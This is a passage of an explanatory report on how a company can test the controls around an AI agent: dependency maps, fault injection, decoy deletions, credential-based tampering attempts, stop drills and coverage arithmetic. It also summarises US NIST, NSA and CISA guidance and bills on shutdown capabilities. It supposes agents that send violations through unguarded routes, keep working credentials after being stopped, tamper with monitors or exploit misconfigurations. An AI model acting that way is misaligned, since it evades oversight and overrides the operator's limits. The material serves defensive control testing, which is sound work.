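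An agent's credentials may also still work after its process is stopped. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May workshop discussed agents that can reach many tools and connected services. Isolating one host may not be enough to contain such an agent. After each drill, the server company should try each of the agent's credentials at every service that previously accepted it.

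The table applies the five tests to the server company.

| Test | What the company does | What counts as a pass | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | Lists everything the check needs and compares it with everything the agent can change | The agent can change nothing on the list | Dependencies that nobody recorded |
| Fault injection | Blocks the decision point's answers for ten minutes | Deletions wait, a stop order still works, and the on-call engineer gets an alert | Faults and combinations that nobody tried |
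| Planted violations | Sends 300 unapproved requests to delete decoy volumes, by every known route | No decoy disappears | A miss rate below 1%, and violations unlike the decoys |
| Attempts with the agent's credentials | Gives two engineers the agent's login and command line for a week | They cannot tamper with or bypass the check, and each try raises an alert | Attacks that need more time or skill |
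| Timed stop drill | Orders four busy agents to stop, one of them during a long copy | The last effect comes within 60 seconds, and no credential works afterwards | How long people take to decide on a stop in a real emergency |

### Coverage

Coverage is the fraction of relevant actions that pass through the check. The catch rate is the fraction of violations the check stops among those actions. With 94% coverage and a 90% catch rate, the check stops 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6% of violations. A better judge can raise that figure to at most 94%, because the other 6% of violations never reach it.

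In the invented case, all 100 attempts took a route the check was supposed to guard. If only 94 of them did, the expected number of breaches would rise from 5.95 to about 11.6. At 75% coverage, the low end of the METR and Redwood estimate for OpenAI's monitoring, a check that catches 90% of the violations that reach it would stop 67.5% of all violations.

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if violations are as common in the uncovered traffic as in the rest. An agent that knows of an unguarded route can send all its violations that way, and the check will stop none of them. But if the uncovered 6% consists entirely of status reports, the gap does not weaken the deletion rule. The company should therefore calculate coverage separately for each rule, counting only actions that could break it.

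Counting those actions is often the hardest part, because an action that bypasses the check may also bypass the log the company counts from. If the proxy records 940 deletions and the company knows of no others, coverage appears to be 100%. If the storage service's own record shows 1,000, coverage is actually 94%. The count should come from a record that is kept by the system where the effect takes place and that the agent cannot edit.

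### What US guidance and bills would require

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The document uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, and defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

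An organisation that followed the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would have to show that its controls work before relying on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want people and AI systems to attack the controls before deployment, but recommend AI attackers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. Under the guidance, senior leaders should let a training run, evaluation or deployment start only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. The organisation also needs shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as agent misbehaviour.

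The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists further measures for separation. Agents must not be able to reach or interfere with monitoring processes and logs. Operators should test the monitors by attacking them, and should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor. They should also place canaries, which are decoys that an agent could touch only after leaving its permitted area. The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, so a low accidental failure rate would not satisfy them.

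The strictest demands apply after an incident. Before restarting the agents, the operator should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also verify that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Participants at the May workshop pointed out that replays are difficult with AI systems, which may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Feeding the recorded actions to the new check avoids this problem but shows only whether the check would have refused them. The operator needs a live test to learn what an agent would try next.

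In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises two omissions. The definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker caused through planted instructions, and the monitoring practice covers the model, its harness, the host and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses. The second omission matters for the server company because its agent could do most of its damage with valid credentials. However, the agencies elsewhere recommend granting minimal access beforehand and revoking any credentials that an agent obtained during an incident.

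The guidance is voluntary, but the National Law Review predicts that it will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. Records of drills and tests would then be useful evidence in a lawsuit. NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to handling security incidents, and to write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

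Bills in Congress would go further, but they were still proposals in October 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. The act would require the companies behind the most powerful AI systems to keep a technical way to shut those systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and on 24 September Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate bill with the same name in the House.

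A duty to maintain a shutdown capability would not settle what counts as proof that the capability works. A developer might have a command that halts its own servers but no list of the copies running elsewhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and many different networks, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. A timed drill could test the command, but the developer would also need an independent inventory of running copies to know which ones the drill had missed.

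These duties would fall on developers, but a shutdown would also affect their customers. If the developer of the server company's model halted it, the agent would stop too, perhaps halfway through moving a database. The company can prepare by including sudden loss of the model among the faults it injects in tests. In each test, it should check that the original database is still complete and that the small program for pausing jobs takes over before the disk fills.
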